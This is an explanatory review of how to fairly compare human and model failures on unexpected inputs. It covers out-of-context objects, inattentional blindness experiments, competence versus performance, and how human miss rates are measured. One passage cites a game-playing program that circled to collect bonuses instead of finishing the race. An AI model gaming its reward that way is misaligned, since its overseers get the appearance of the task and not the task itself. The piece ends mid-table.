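# Comparing human and model failures on unexpected inputs: how to make the test fair

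## Unexpected inputs and the comparison of people with models

Models that interpret images sometimes fail when a picture contains something unusual, and so do people. The fields that study these failures rarely test their subjects in the same way. Computer scientists score models on large collections of labelled images, while experimental psychologists give people a task on a screen and record what they report.

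Each field has a well-known result. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, pasted an elephant from another photograph into a photograph of a living room. An object detector, a program that locates and names the things in an image, failed to report the elephant at many positions and labelled it a chair at one. Simons and Chabris (1999), in *Gorillas in our midst*, asked people to count the passes in a film of a basketball game, and about half failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the players.

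Rosenfeld and colleagues ran their elephant test only on detectors. For the human side, they relied on common sense and on earlier work in which people recognised objects out of context but took longer to do it. Quanta Magazine's *Machine Learning Confronts the Elephant in the Room* still presented the result as people outperforming models on a test that "a child could accomplish with ease", and Rosenfeld told the magazine that a human "would likely notice" an elephant in a room. The gorilla experiment suggests that common sense is a poor guide here. It doesn't show that people would miss the elephant, because the people watching basketball also had to count, while the detector had no second task.

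### Kinds of unexpected input

An unexpected input breaks the regularities that a person or model has learned, or falls outside the assigned task. The term covers at least four kinds of input.

An **out-of-context object** is a familiar object in a scene, place or size where it rarely occurs. The detector's training images included both elephants and living rooms, but the combination was new. Such cases also occur in unedited photographs. In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) searched ordinary photographs for objects that the rest of the scene makes improbable. In a picture of an office, GPT-5 (OpenAI's model of August 2025) correctly reported a computer mouse but failed to recognise a prominent train. Li and colleagues also count the reverse case, in which an expected object is missing. GPT-5 reported a ball in a picture of a baseball field that had no ball on it.

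An **object outside the assigned task** can be something that normally belongs in the scene. Simons and Chabris give the example of someone who scans a crowded cinema for a free seat, looks straight at some friends who are waving, and doesn't see them. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, the failure to notice a visible, unexpected thing while attention is on another task. Testing for something similar in a model requires one that can be given a task. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes such a test, in which the instruction was to count the ribs in chest images that also contained an added star or disc.

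The gorilla falls under both headings. It is out of place in a basketball game, and people counting passes have no reason to look for it, so either could explain why someone misses it.

A **distorted or adversarial image** has normal content but unusual pixels. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, tested recognition under twelve kinds of alteration, including noise, blur, low contrast and rotation. An adversarial image contains an alteration designed to change a model's answer. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, collects examples, including a daisy that a slight change turns into a "jaguar" and a meaningless pattern that a network labels "crossword puzzle". This category also overlaps with others. Pasting an object into a scene leaves abrupt edges that natural photographs rarely contain,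 so the elephant in the living room is to some degree a distorted image as well.

The last kind is an **odd sentence in a text**, such as a line about a goat's birthday in a lease or an irrelevant fact in an arithmetic problem.

The main subject here is objects that are out of context or outside the assigned task. Psychologists have measured how people do with both kinds. The object can be large and in plain view, so poor eyesight or a degraded signal does not explain a miss. Distorted images matter mostly because researchers developed many of the methods of fair comparison on them.

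### How models take an input and give an answer

These image models all start from a grid of numbers that give the brightness and colour of each pixel. A neural network passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from the output of the layer before, and later layers respond to larger and more abstract features than earlier ones. The models differ in what they output and in whether they take any input besides the image.

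An **image classifier** chooses one label for the whole picture from a fixed list. Its last layer produces a number $z_k$ for each category $k$, and a function called softmax turns these into positive shares that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A standard classifier answers with the category it gives the highest probability. Many classifiers use the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and more than a hundred of those categories are dog breeds. A standard classifier cannot answer "none of these" or "looks like a crossword but isn't one". It also does not list everything in an image, so answering "couch" for a living room with an elephant in it does not show that it failed to detect the elephant.

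People don't naturally sort dogs into a hundred breeds, so Geirhos and colleagues grouped ImageNet categories under 16 everyday words such as dog, car and chair. They added up the network's probabilities within each group and took the group with the largest sum as its answer. This can produce a different answer from the network's top label. Suppose a network gives one breed of cat a probability of 0.3, two breeds of dog 0.2 each, and all other cats and dogs zero. Its top label is a cat, but its answer on the 16-way test is "dog" because the dog probabilities add up to 0.4.

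An **object detector** outputs a list of detections, each with the coordinates of a box, a category, and a confidence score. It can return hundreds of low-scoring detections, so users set a threshold and ignore everything below it. Rosenfeld and colleagues displayed only detections with a score above 0.5. Li and colleagues, who tested two detectors that accept category names as text, counted a score of 0.25 or more as a "yes". An elephant with a score of 0.4 would be a miss under the first rule and a success under the second. Detectors usually also discard boxes that overlap heavily with a higher-scoring box. This may be one reason why pasting an object into a picture can change what the detector reports elsewhere in it. If the new object removes one box, a neighbouring box that it had suppressed can reappear.

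A **vision-language model** takes both an image and text as input. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two families. A dual encoder, such as CLIP, turns the image into one list of numbers and each candidate caption into another, then picks the caption whose list is closest to the image's. It processes the image without access to the question. An autoregressive model converts the image into units that a language model can process together with the words of the question, then writes its answer piece by piece. Chat assistants that accept pictures belong to this family.

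Free text must be interpreted before it can be scored. Li and colleagues asked whether an object was present, searched each reply for an explicit "yes" or "no", and used GPT-5 to classify replies that contained neither. Such a question also names the object, which tells the model what to look for. A request to describe the picture gives no such help, and a request to count ribs directs the model to something else. Classifiers and detectors with a fixed list of categories take no instructions, so a request can't direct them away from the object.

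### How an experiment gets an answer from a person

Most laboratory studies of recognition run hundreds of short trials per person. In *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?* (2017), each trial began with a mark at the centre of the screen for half a second to fix the participant's gaze. The image then appeared for 100 milliseconds, followed by the mark for another half second and a screen with eight categories. The participant had to pick one even when unsure, much like a classifier.

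Geirhos and colleagues showed participants each image for 200 milliseconds, followed immediately by a patch of visual noise, and had them click on one of the 16 categories. They used the short exposure and the noise to make people process images more like the networks do. Standard classifiers pass information in one direction only, while the brain also sends signals back to earlier stages of processing, and the noise minimizes that feedback.

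Testing surprise requires a different design, because a person can be surprised by the same thing only once. Simons and Chabris told each observer which team to watch and had them count its passes silently. After the film, the observers wrote down their counts and then answered a series of unannounced questions, from whether they had noticed anything unusual to whether they had seen a gorilla walk across the screen. The experimenters discarded the results of anyone who already knew of the effect. Each observer therefore provided only one data point, and the main analysis included 192 people. Geirhos and colleagues, by contrast, got 82,880 trials from groups of mostly five or six people. A model that keeps no memory between sessions can be tested on the same unexpected input a thousand times, each time as if it were the first, which is convenient for the experimenter but impossible with people.

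### The parts of a comparison

Any comparison of people with models has six parts, and the two sides can differ in each of them.

| Part | For a person | For a model |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A picture on a screen, sharp only near the point of gaze | A grid of pixels, equally sharp throughout |
| Viewing conditions | Exposure time, picture size, distance from the screen | Resolution, amount of computation before the answer |
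| Instructions | What the experimenter asks for, and when | The prompt, if the model accepts one |
| Allowed answers | A few buttons, or the person's own words | A fixed list of labels, a list of boxes, or free text |
| Scoring | Which reports count as noticing | A score threshold, or a rule for reading the text |
| Population | Who takes part, and what they already know | Which model and version, and what it trained on |

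A difference in instructions can create the whole gap between people's scores and a model's. Suppose an experimenter has 100 photographs of kitchens, each with a trombone in the sink. People who can look for as long as they like and are asked "What is in the sink?" name the trombone in 98 of the pictures. A model given the request "Describe this kitchen in one sentence" mentions it in 60. When people are given the model's request, they also mention the trombone in about 60, because one sentence has no room for everything in a kitchen.

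When people and the model are both asked the question about the sink, the model names the trombone in 80 pictures and people name it in 98. This time the gap is real. If people saw each picture for only a tenth of a second, they might also name the trombone in only 80. The experimenter would then report that people and the model do equally well, because the short viewing time had hidden the difference.

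Shimon Ullman and colleagues reported in 2016 that people's ability to recognise an object drops sharply when a small crop of a photograph is made slightly smaller. The share of people who recognised the object fell by 0.71, on average, at that last step. For computer vision algorithms on the same crops, the drop was only 0.14, and the researchers concluded that human vision uses features which the algorithms lack. But they had used people's responses to choose the crops. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, repeated the search using a network's responses instead, and the network's probability for the correct label fell by 0.99. The network depended on different crops from people, but both showed a sudden drop in recognition.

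Viewing conditions can change whether a model outscores people. Kang and colleagues put the same questions about images to 20 models and to people. Thirteen of the models beat people who saw each picture for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards. Only six beat people who read the question first and looked for as long as they wanted. For most published human scores, readers can't tell which of these conditions is the closer match. Kang and colleagues audited 101 reports that introduced tests of this type and found that 52 gave no human score and only one stated a time limit.

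A mismatch can favour either side. *CogArena* (2026), a set of psychology experiments adapted for AI agents, compares agents on one visual recognition task with people from an earlier study. The people saw photographs, while the agents get composed images that are probably easier, which would make the agents' results look better than they should.

The obvious remedy is to give people and models the same test. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind proposal, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend using the same instructions, response format and access to tools for both, and testing a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The observers in the gorilla experiment, by contrast, were nearly all undergraduates. *CogGym* (2026) uses software to automate part of this, converting each trial of a human experiment into a prompt with the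 instructions, images and answer options that people were given.

Using identical materials equalizes only some of the six parts. A network receives a photograph at full sharpness, but a person sees it through an eye that is blurry away from the centre. Funke and colleagues also point out that exposure time has no direct equivalent in a program that keeps no state from one moment to the next. Past experience is even harder to match. *When Pigs Fly* (2021), a study of people and networks on out-of-context images, calls a completely fair comparison "close to impossible" because people bring decades of seeing to the test. As a partial solution, it measured how much an altered context changed each side's performance relative to a normal one.

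A test is fair if the remaining differences don't decide the result. A failure then reflects what a system lacks (its competence) and not the limits of one test (its performance), in the terms Firestone borrows from linguistics. The question is whether neural networks given a fair test still fail on out-of-context objects and on objects outside their task in ways that people do not. Networks could miss more of these objects than people do, miss about as many but different ones, or make errors people never make, such as leaving a row of books off the list because an elephant has appeared across the room.

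## Stating the claim that the comparison is to test

The sentence "models fail on unexpected inputs and people do not" can mean that a model is less reliable than people at some job as people actually do it, that the model lacks a capacity people have, or that the model does not process inputs as people do. Evidence for one of these claims may not be evidence for another, and an experimenter has to match people and models on different things to test each.

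### Job, capacity and process

Suppose a railway is deciding whether a program should replace the staff who watch its cameras for objects on the track. The railway needs to test a job claim, so it should compare the program with the people who would otherwise do the job. It has no reason to equalise eyesight, viewing time or alertness. If the staff are drowsy at four in the morning, the program should be compared with drowsy staff. But the work has to match, so the staff and the program should get the same footage and the same penalties for misses and false alarms.

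The mix of footage can decide the result. Say the program misses 1% of ordinary objects and 30% of out-of-context ones, while the staff miss 3% and 10%. If one object in a hundred is out of context, the program misses about 1.3% of all objects and the staff about 3.1%. If half the objects are out of context, the program misses 15.5% and the staff 6.5%. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) attributes some of the contradictory headlines about AI and human ability to differences in the mix of tasks and to human samples chosen because they are "easy to get".

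An employer can also infer less from a program's average performance than from a person's. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) points out that human applicants differ in expertise but usually share basic abilities to perceive, reason and communicate, and nobody can assume the same of AI systems. A program's good record on ordinary footage is therefore weak evidence about how it will handle a sofa on the rails.

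A capacity claim covers more than any one job. *Just aware enough* (2026), a paper on evaluating awareness in artificial systems, cites Harding and Sharadin's definition, under which a model has a capability if, under appropriate conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries". It isn't obvious what it means for a program to try, but the definition shows why the railway's test would be the wrong one here. Drowsiness or blurry footage can cause a miss in someone who is perfectly able to recognise a sofa, so a test of capacity has to remove such conditions or allow for them.

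A process claim is about how an observer reaches an answer, and equal scores can't establish that two observers reach it the same way. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) compared people with three AI models on 480 puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. OpenAI's o3 solved about 76% of the puzzles when it received the grids as numbers and could run code, while people solved 73%.

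Beger and colleagues also collected the rules that people and models stated in words. About 27% of o3's correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or that fitted the examples without capturing the intended idea, compared with about 7% for people. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 instead took the numbers that occurred least often and returned the second smallest. This gave the right answer only because of the arbitrary numbers that stood for the colours.

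However, the people in this study saw pictures, and no one has tested whether people given numbers would find the same shortcuts. This difference matters a great deal for the claim that people and models reason differently, because they had different materials to reason about. It matters little if the aim is to show that a high score can hide an unintended method.

### Competence and performance

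A job claim concerns only what a system does, while a capacity claim concerns what it could do, and its behavior is often an unreliable guide to that. Since Noam Chomsky's work of the 1960s, linguists have called what a system knows or can do its competence, and what it shows on a particular occasion its performance. Firestone gives the example of a native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday". The speaker knows the past tense of "swim" and has made a slip, whereas someone who speaks only English and fails to understand a sentence in Mandarin lacks the knowledge.

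A performance constraint is anything that keeps a competence from showing, such as poor memory, a short viewing time or a restrictive set of answers. Psychologists who study infants and animals have long dealt with such constraints, and Firestone draws on one case from each field.

Babies might drop their favourite toys because they don't know that unsupported objects fall, or just because they have poor motor control. Psychologists therefore devised a test that doesn't require infants to use their hands. They showed infants puppet shows in which an object either rested on a surface or floated with nothing beneath it, and the infants stared longer at the floating object. Firestone concludes that they "knew about gravity all along". Strictly, the staring shows only that infants distinguish the two scenes and find one more worth looking at, but that is still much more than the dropped toys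 suggested.

The other case ended differently. Chimpanzees that grow up around English speakers don't start speaking English, but this may be because their vocal tracts can't produce the sounds. So researchers taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, who grew up with human parents and children. Nim learned some signs and short phrases, but his vocabulary stayed far smaller than that of children with similar experience, and he never acquired the syntax that lets signers embed one phrase in another and build new sentences. One chimpanzee is a small sample, and Firestone says only that we "might feel safer" in concluding that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

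Saying that a program "knows" something may seem to assume that it has a mind. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define performance and competence without using the word. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

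By these definitions, the puzzle study also contains a case like that of the infants. When Beger and colleagues presented the grids as images, o3 produced the correct output for only 29% of them but stated the intended rule for 40%. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 6% and 24%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid in the image, so they could identify a rule and still fail to produce the correct output. Someone who looked only at the scores would have underestimated how often the models had found the rule.

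### Biases in judging machines

People who compare humans with machines often examine only the machines closely. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, calls one result of this "anthropofabulation", which combines the error of defining an ability by the way humans show it with the error of exaggerating how well humans do. The exaggeration comes from introspection and common sense, which make human thought seem more rational and less dependent on circumstances than psychologists have found it to be.

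Buckner describes experimenters who tested children on a familiar caregiver's lap and chimpanzees behind Plexiglas with strangers of another species. They then attributed the difference in results to the animals' minds. Those who assumed human ability doesn't depend on such comforts saw no reason to provide them to the chimpanzees.

Buckner's example for AI is a program that learned to play a boat-racing game by circling to collect bonuses, never finishing the race. Critics saw this as evidence that such programs don't understand the problems they are trained on. But human players of *Fallout 4* have spent twelve hours at a stretch building and dismantling copper statues of a baseball player, because each one earns a little experience, and nobody infers that they have misunderstood the game. Buckner concludes that the designers rewarded the wrong thing in both cases.

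The charge fits the claim that anyone would notice an elephant in a living room, because that claim wasn't based on any measurement of people. This is a reason to measure people, but it doesn't make the detector any better. Even if people miss as many elephants as the detector does, a railway that can't tolerate such misses needs something better than either. Buckner claims only that some popular arguments against the idea that networks and people think alike rely on a flattering picture of people, and doesn't claim to have shown that the idea is true.

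Millière and Rathkopf describe two biases that can occur even when researchers have good human data. One, which they call auxiliary oversight, is the assumption that a model's failure on a test of some competence always means that it lacks the competence. In their example, a 2022 study by Lakretz and colleagues found that people were better than language models at matching distant subjects and verbs in sentences with several clauses nested inside one another. Andrew Lampinen then pointed out that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the test. When he put a few worked examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

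The other bias, mechanistic chauvinism, is to deny that a model has a competence just because its method differs from the human one. A mechanistic chauvinist treats a process claim as if it were a capacity claim. Suppose a model has learned a general procedure for addition that no person uses. Millière and Rathkopf would call the model competent, because the procedure works for new sums. They wouldn't call a model competent if it looked up answers in a table of memorised sums, because it would fail on any sum that isn't in the table.

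Some of the rules that Beger and colleagues mark down as ones people wouldn't use also failed by Millière and Rathkopf's own standard of generality, so marking them down isn't an example of this, though it might seem to be. In a puzzle where the solver had to remove the top and bottom objects, Gemini sorted the shapes by size, broke ties by the number that stood for each colour, and removed the first two. The rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the new grid.

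### Whether the distinction can excuse any failure

If a failure never proves that a competence is missing, a model's defenders can explain away any failure by blaming the prompt, the image resolution, the time allowed or some other test condition. Buckner himself warns that people can define a competence in different ways, which invites "evaluative differences to masquerade as empirical ones". For example, a defender can define it so narrowly that every failure falls outside it, while a critic can define it so strictly that no success counts.

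A dispute about analogies shows how hard it can be to tell an excuse from an explanation. Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat the average person at completing patterns of letters. Lewis and Mitchell found that the models' scores fell when the test was repeated with a shuffled alphabet, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet requires the solver to count letter positions, which the models did badly unless they could run code. They offered this explanation after the failure, so on its own it is no better supported than Lewis and Mitchell's.

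The remedy is to treat the excuse as a prediction. Anyone who blames a constraint has to name it before the next test, and the excuse holds only if removing the constraint changes the result. For the letter patterns, this means giving the models a way to count and seeing whether their scores recover. The same test applies to the well-known failure of language models to count the letters in "strawberry". *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) compares this failure to a limit of perception, because a model may receive the word in chunks such as "str", "aw" and "berry" rather than as single letters. If the chunks cause the failure, a model that gets the letters one at a time should count them correctly. If it still miscounts, the chunks were at most part of the reason.

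Both of Firestone's cases follow this rule. The psychologists attributed the infants' failure to their hands, and got a different result when they used a test that didn't require them. Nim still failed after his teachers removed the need for a voice. Firestone asks people who compare humans and machines to do what developmental psychologists already do, which is to test whether a constraint explains the difference or give reasons why it can't. He also describes a machine case like Nim's, in which networks failed at judging whether two shapes are the same, although no such constraint seemed to be the cause.

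*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) turns the rule into a measurement for models that take images and text. The experimenter lists the prerequisites of a task $X$, then intervenes on them and records how often the model succeeds:

$$\mathrm{Cap}(X;a)=P\big(X=1 \mid do(A_{\mathrm{Pa}(X)}=a)\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{Pa}(X)$ stands for the prerequisites, and $do$ means that the experimenter sets their state rather than just observing it. The state $a$ is 1 when the model receives correct information about the prerequisites, 0 when it receives false information, and $\varnothing$ when it receives none. Suppose the task is to judge whether an object belongs in a scene, and the prerequisites are to identify the object and the scene. A model gets 55% right without help. If it gets 90% when told what each picture shows, such as a trombone in a kitchen, its main difficulty was recognising the object and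 the scene. If it gets 57%, the difficulty is in the judgement itself or in a prerequisite that the experimenter failed to list.

Too much help can also let a model pass without the ability being tested. A model that answers "yes" to every question will pass when asked whether there is an elephant in the room, so the experimenter has to ask the same question about rooms without one. Recognising a good answer may also be easier than producing it. *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how models respond to people in crisis, took requirements that a model's reply had failed and matched them with replies that met them. For 85% of the failures, weighted by importance, the model could pick out the better reply when told the requirement, but did not prefer it otherwise. It could not tell the difference in only 4%. This is good evidence that the models understood most of the requirements, but weaker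 evidence that they could have written the better replies.

At some point, removing a constraint on a model becomes teaching it. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as latent if prompting or steering the model can bring it out, and as absent if the model has to be trained further. Firestone, by contrast, counts some abilities that appear only after different training as present all along. Many image networks classify a cat with the texture of elephant skin as an elephant, but networks trained on pictures whose texture doesn't indicate the category classify by shape. He takes this to show that networks could always use shape, but that their usual training didn't require it. Both descriptions can be right, because the original trained network lacked the ability but networks of that type can acquire it. A capacity claim therefore has to specify whether it is about a particular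 trained model or a whole type of network.

No series of tests can rule out every constraint that might explain a failure. Firestone concedes that an even more accommodating test might one day show that Nim could learn language. But each time researchers remove a constraint and the failure persists, fewer possible explanations of this kind remain, and anyone who thinks another constraint is responsible has to name it and run the test.

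### One sentence as three testable claims

Each of the three senses of "models fail on out-of-context objects and people do not" needs its own experiment and has to name a particular model.

As a job claim, it could read: *on a year of footage from this railway, the program misses a larger share of the out-of-context objects on the track than the staff on duty, at the same rate of false alarms.* The staff work their normal shifts, and the program gets the pictures the cameras deliver in normal use. If a year brings too few such objects, the railway can plant some, but it shouldn't warn the staff, because they would then watch more closely than usual. The claim is false if the program's share of misses is no larger than the staff's, however strange its mistakes look.

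The capacity claim is that *the model names objects in their usual scenes as well as people do, but names fewer of the same objects in unusual scenes, even when the scene is the only obstacle.* The experimenter compares how far accuracy drops for people and for the model between the expected and unexpected versions of the same input. Suppose people fall from 95% to 93% and the model from 95% to 70%. The experimenter then lists what else might explain the model's larger drop, such as low resolution, visible edges around pasted objects, or a question that doesn't direct the model to the object, and removes these one at a time, in both usual and unusual scenes. If the model reaches 92% in unusual scenes once the question points to the right spot, it had the capacity and the original question concealed it. If it stays near 70% throughout, the claim holds for that model as far as anyone has tested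 it.

The process version of the claim is that *when the pictures are hard enough that people and the model make the same number of errors, they fail on different pictures, and different kinds of misplacement cause most of their errors.* For example, people might struggle most with objects in impossible positions, such as a floating sofa, and the model with objects in the wrong kind of room. To test this, the experimenter has to give people and the model the same pictures and answer choices, put comparable limits on what they can see, and record every answer, not just the totals. If people and the model fail on largely the same pictures, that counts against the claim, even if the model does much worse than people under ordinary viewing conditions.

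## How often people miss what they are not looking for

All three versions of the claim need a human failure rate to compare with the model's. Since the 1970s, psychologists have measured how often people miss objects outside their assigned task, and the rate varies widely. In the gorilla experiment, Simons and Chabris tested sixteen combinations of film and task on twelve people each. On average, about half of people missed the unexpected figure, but nobody missed it in one combination, and eleven of the twelve missed it in each of two others.

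### The standard procedure

Arien Mack and Irvin Rock worked out the usual laboratory procedure in the 1990s:

1. Observers do a demanding task a few times with nothing unusual on the screen. In Mack and Rock's version, a large cross appears briefly and observers judge which of its arms is longer.
2. On the fourth trial, called the critical trial, an unexpected object appears at the same time as the cross.
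3. Observers judge the cross as before, and then the experimenter asks whether they saw anything else.
4. A divided-attention trial follows. Observers still judge the cross, but they now know that something else might appear.
5. On a full-attention trial, observers ignore the cross and look only for the object.

The last two trials are controls. If 70% of observers report the object on the critical trial and 95% report it on the full-attention trial, then 30% missed it on the critical trial, but inattentional blindness accounts for only 25 of those 30 points. The other 5% of observers didn't see the object even when they were looking for it. A protocol from JoVE, a journal of filmed laboratory methods, uses three sets of three trials, one set for each state of attention, and the object appears only on the last trial of each set.

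Each person provides only one usable critical trial, so an experimenter can measure what share of a group misses something but not how often a particular person does. Estimating that share precisely takes a lot of people. When observers counted the white team's passes in a film shot with a single camera, five of twelve noticed the gorilla. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval for the share who notice runs from 19% to 68%.

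In Mack and Rock's experiments, about 25% of people missed an unexpected object when the cross they were judging was at the centre of their gaze and the object was slightly to one side. When the two swapped places, about 75% missed the object, although they were looking directly at it. Simons and Chabris suggest that people had moved their attention away from the centre to judge the cross, and may have suppressed whatever appeared at the centre.

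How often people miss an object also depends on what it is. Mack and Rock's observers typically noticed a smiley face or their own name, but tended to miss the name if one letter was wrong. Ding, Simons and colleagues (2024) confirmed that people notice a simple drawing of a face more often when it is upright than when inverted or scrambled (*Are Familiar Objects More Likely to Be Noticed in an Inattentional Blindness Task?*).

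### Task load and attentional set

Simons and Chabris made counting harder for half their observers by asking for separate totals of bounced and aerial passes. In this group, 45% noticed the unexpected figure, which was either the gorilla or a woman with an umbrella, compared with 64% of those who kept a single count. Most of the difference came from films that superimposed the players and the figure as half-transparent images. In the single-camera films, where everyone looked solid, 62% noticed the figure with the harder count and 71% with the easier one, a difference that could be due to chance.

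Without a task, people may not miss the figure at all. Ulric Neisser made the first umbrella film in the 1970s. Only 6 of 28 people who were monitoring passes reported the woman, while people who just watched the screen always noticed her. But people can become absorbed without being given a task. Around 1960 the parapsychologist A. D. Cornell put on a sheet and walked back and forth across a cinema stage for 50 seconds during a trailer. About a third of the audience did not report seeing a ghost.

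Whether people notice something unexpected also depends on what they are counting. The gorilla suit was black, and 58% of the people who followed the black team noticed it, compared with 27% of those who followed the white team. The woman with the umbrella wore pale colours unlike either team's, and people noticed her about equally often whichever team they followed.

An attentional set is what an observer has been told, or has prepared, to look for. Steven Most and colleagues tested its effect in 2001 with black and white letters that drifted around a screen. Observers counted how often the letters of one colour touched the edge, and on the critical trial an unexpected cross drifted through the display. Nearly everyone noticed a cross in the colour they were following, and hardly anyone noticed one in the colour they were ignoring. Almost 30% of observers missed a bright red cross, although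 it was the only red object on the screen and stayed in view for five seconds.

Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, found a similar split with bouncing squares. 29% of people missed the unexpected shape when it had the colour of the squares they were counting, and 87% missed it when it had the other colour. Simons and Chabris had pointed out that such results could arise because people pick out whatever resembles the things they follow, or because they suppress whatever resembles the things they ignore. Later experiments suggest that suppression can extend well beyond the ignored colours. When the ignored shapes came in several colours, people missed nearly every unexpected object in a colour they weren't following, even if that colour had not appeared on the screen before.

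### Radiologists and drivers

Experts miss things in their own field too. In 2013, Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search five chest scans for lung nodules, small growths that can be cancerous. Each scan was a stack of images that the radiologist scrolled through. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty of the 24 radiologists (83%) did not report it, though all of them could see it when the researchers showed them the image again.

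Eye tracking showed that 12 of the 20 radiologists who missed the gorilla had looked straight at it, so looking in the wrong place can't explain most of the misses.

The researchers also gave the search to 25 people without medical training, and none of them reported the gorilla. The radiologists were far better at the assigned task, finding about 55% of the nodules compared with the untrained group's 12%. Four radiologists reported the gorilla, which is weak evidence that expertise helps people notice objects outside the task.

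A radiologist has no reason to look for a gorilla, because it has no medical meaning. Other experimenters have used findings that matter to the patient, such as a large breast mass. The review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* identifies five radiology studies that used either a medically irrelevant object or a finding that matters to the patient.

*The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* describes an experiment by Kristen Pammer and colleagues in which the unexpected object was even more relevant to the task. People saw photographs of roads for a second and a half and judged whether it was safe to drive there. Ten per cent did not report a child running towards the road, and more than half did not report an adult or child standing beside it. People may have missed the standing person more often because that person might not have affected their answer, whereas the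 running child should have decided it.

Cognitive ability does little to predict who will notice an unexpected object. Kreitz, Furley and colleagues (2015), in *Inattentional Blindness and Individual Differences in Cognitive Abilities*, measured abilities such as working memory and breadth of attention. None of them predicted noticing in tasks with moving displays. Working memory predicted it only in a static task where the object appeared near the focus of attention, and the relationship was fairly weak.

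### Speed and time on screen

People miss a fast object less often than a slow one, even if it is visible for much less time. Wallisch, Mackey and colleagues (2023), in *The visible gorilla*, tested this on 4,493 people in three experiments. They began with basketball films, including new ones in which the gorilla moved faster. Of the people counting the white team's passes, 63% noticed the gorilla in the original film, where it was on screen for ten seconds, and 77% noticed it when it crossed in two seconds. More than 90% of those counting the black team's passes noticed the gorilla in every version.

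Films differ in many ways besides the gorilla's speed, so the second experiment replaced the players with moving dots. People counted how often dots of one colour crossed a line in the middle of the screen while an unexpected black object passed through. Among people counting white dots, 21% noticed an object moving at the same speed as the dots, and 75% noticed one moving eight times as fast. The slow object was in view for six seconds and the fast one for three quarters of a second.

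People might have noticed the fast object because it moved differently from the dots, rather than because it was fast, so Wallisch and colleagues added objects that moved more slowly than the dots. When the object was in a colour that people weren't counting, 14% noticed it at a quarter of the dots' speed, 9% at the same speed and 48% at eight times the speed. Moving more slowly than the dots made an object only slightly more noticeable. Above the dots' speed, each doubling of speed raised the share of people who noticed by about 11 percentage points.

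A study of the usual size would not have established this 11-point effect. When Wallisch and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples of 200 people from their data, the margin of error was typically 12.5 points in either direction.

Extra viewing time helps less than one might expect. In the three experiments of *Now or never*, showing an unexpected object for 1.5 seconds instead of 5 lowered the share of people who noticed it by at most 12.7 percentage points. Most people who noticed the object did so in the first 1.5 seconds.

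The gorilla film is now so famous that it is hard to find people who don't know about it. Wallisch and colleagues contrast the 63% who noticed the gorilla in their study with the 8% of people counting the white team's passes who noticed it in 1999. But the 8% comes from the half-transparent film, in which the gorilla was on screen for five seconds. The ten-second film they reused seems to be a single-camera version in which the gorilla stops among the players and thumps its chest. Six of twelve people noticed the gorilla in that version in 1999. The rise from 50% to 63% could easily be chance, so it gives little idea of how much the film's fame has changed the result.

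### Failing to see or failing to report

These experiments count people as having missed an object if they say no when asked whether they noticed it. But someone might have glimpsed it and said no because they were unsure, or because they worried that a yes would look like neglecting the task. The question would then be a performance constraint, because it would fail to reveal something the person saw. People might also see the object and forget it at once, which is known as inattentional amnesia.

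An early experiment by Robert Becklen and Daniel Cervone is evidence against the idea that people notice the woman and then forget her. They stopped the umbrella film at different moments and questioned people straight away. About a third reported the woman, whether the film ran to the end or stopped just after she had left. When it stopped with her halfway across the screen, only 7% did. Forgetting could explain this result only if it happened almost instantly.

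Nartker and colleagues looked for signs of underreporting in five experiments with more than 25,000 people, each of whom did a single critical trial. In the first, 374 people judged the arms of a cross, and on the fourth trial a red line appeared near the left or right edge of the display. Afterwards, 107 said they had noticed nothing unusual. The researchers then told them about the line and asked them to guess which side it had been on. Of those 107, 64% guessed correctly, compared with the 50% expected from blind guessing.

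A single answer can't reliably measure one person's sensitivity, so Nartker and colleagues pooled the answers and analysed them as if they came from a single "super subject". They used d′, which measures how well an observer tells two possibilities apart, regardless of any bias toward one answer. Pure guessing gives a d′ of zero. It was above zero for the line's side and colour. In two longer experiments with bouncing squares, it was above zero for the unexpected shape's colour and form, but not reliably for its side.

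The journal eLife published the reviewers' objections together with replies from Nartker and colleagues. One reviewer worked out how much the forced guesses would change the usual miss rates. In the first experiment, 39 people guessed the wrong side, so about 39 of the 68 who guessed correctly were presumably lucky. The other 29 must have picked up something, and counting them as noticers lowers the miss rate from 28.6% to 20.9%. The same correction gives these figures for all five experiments:

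| Task and unexpected object | People who had the object on screen | Said they noticed nothing | After the reviewer's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross; red line | 374 | 28.6% | 20.9% |
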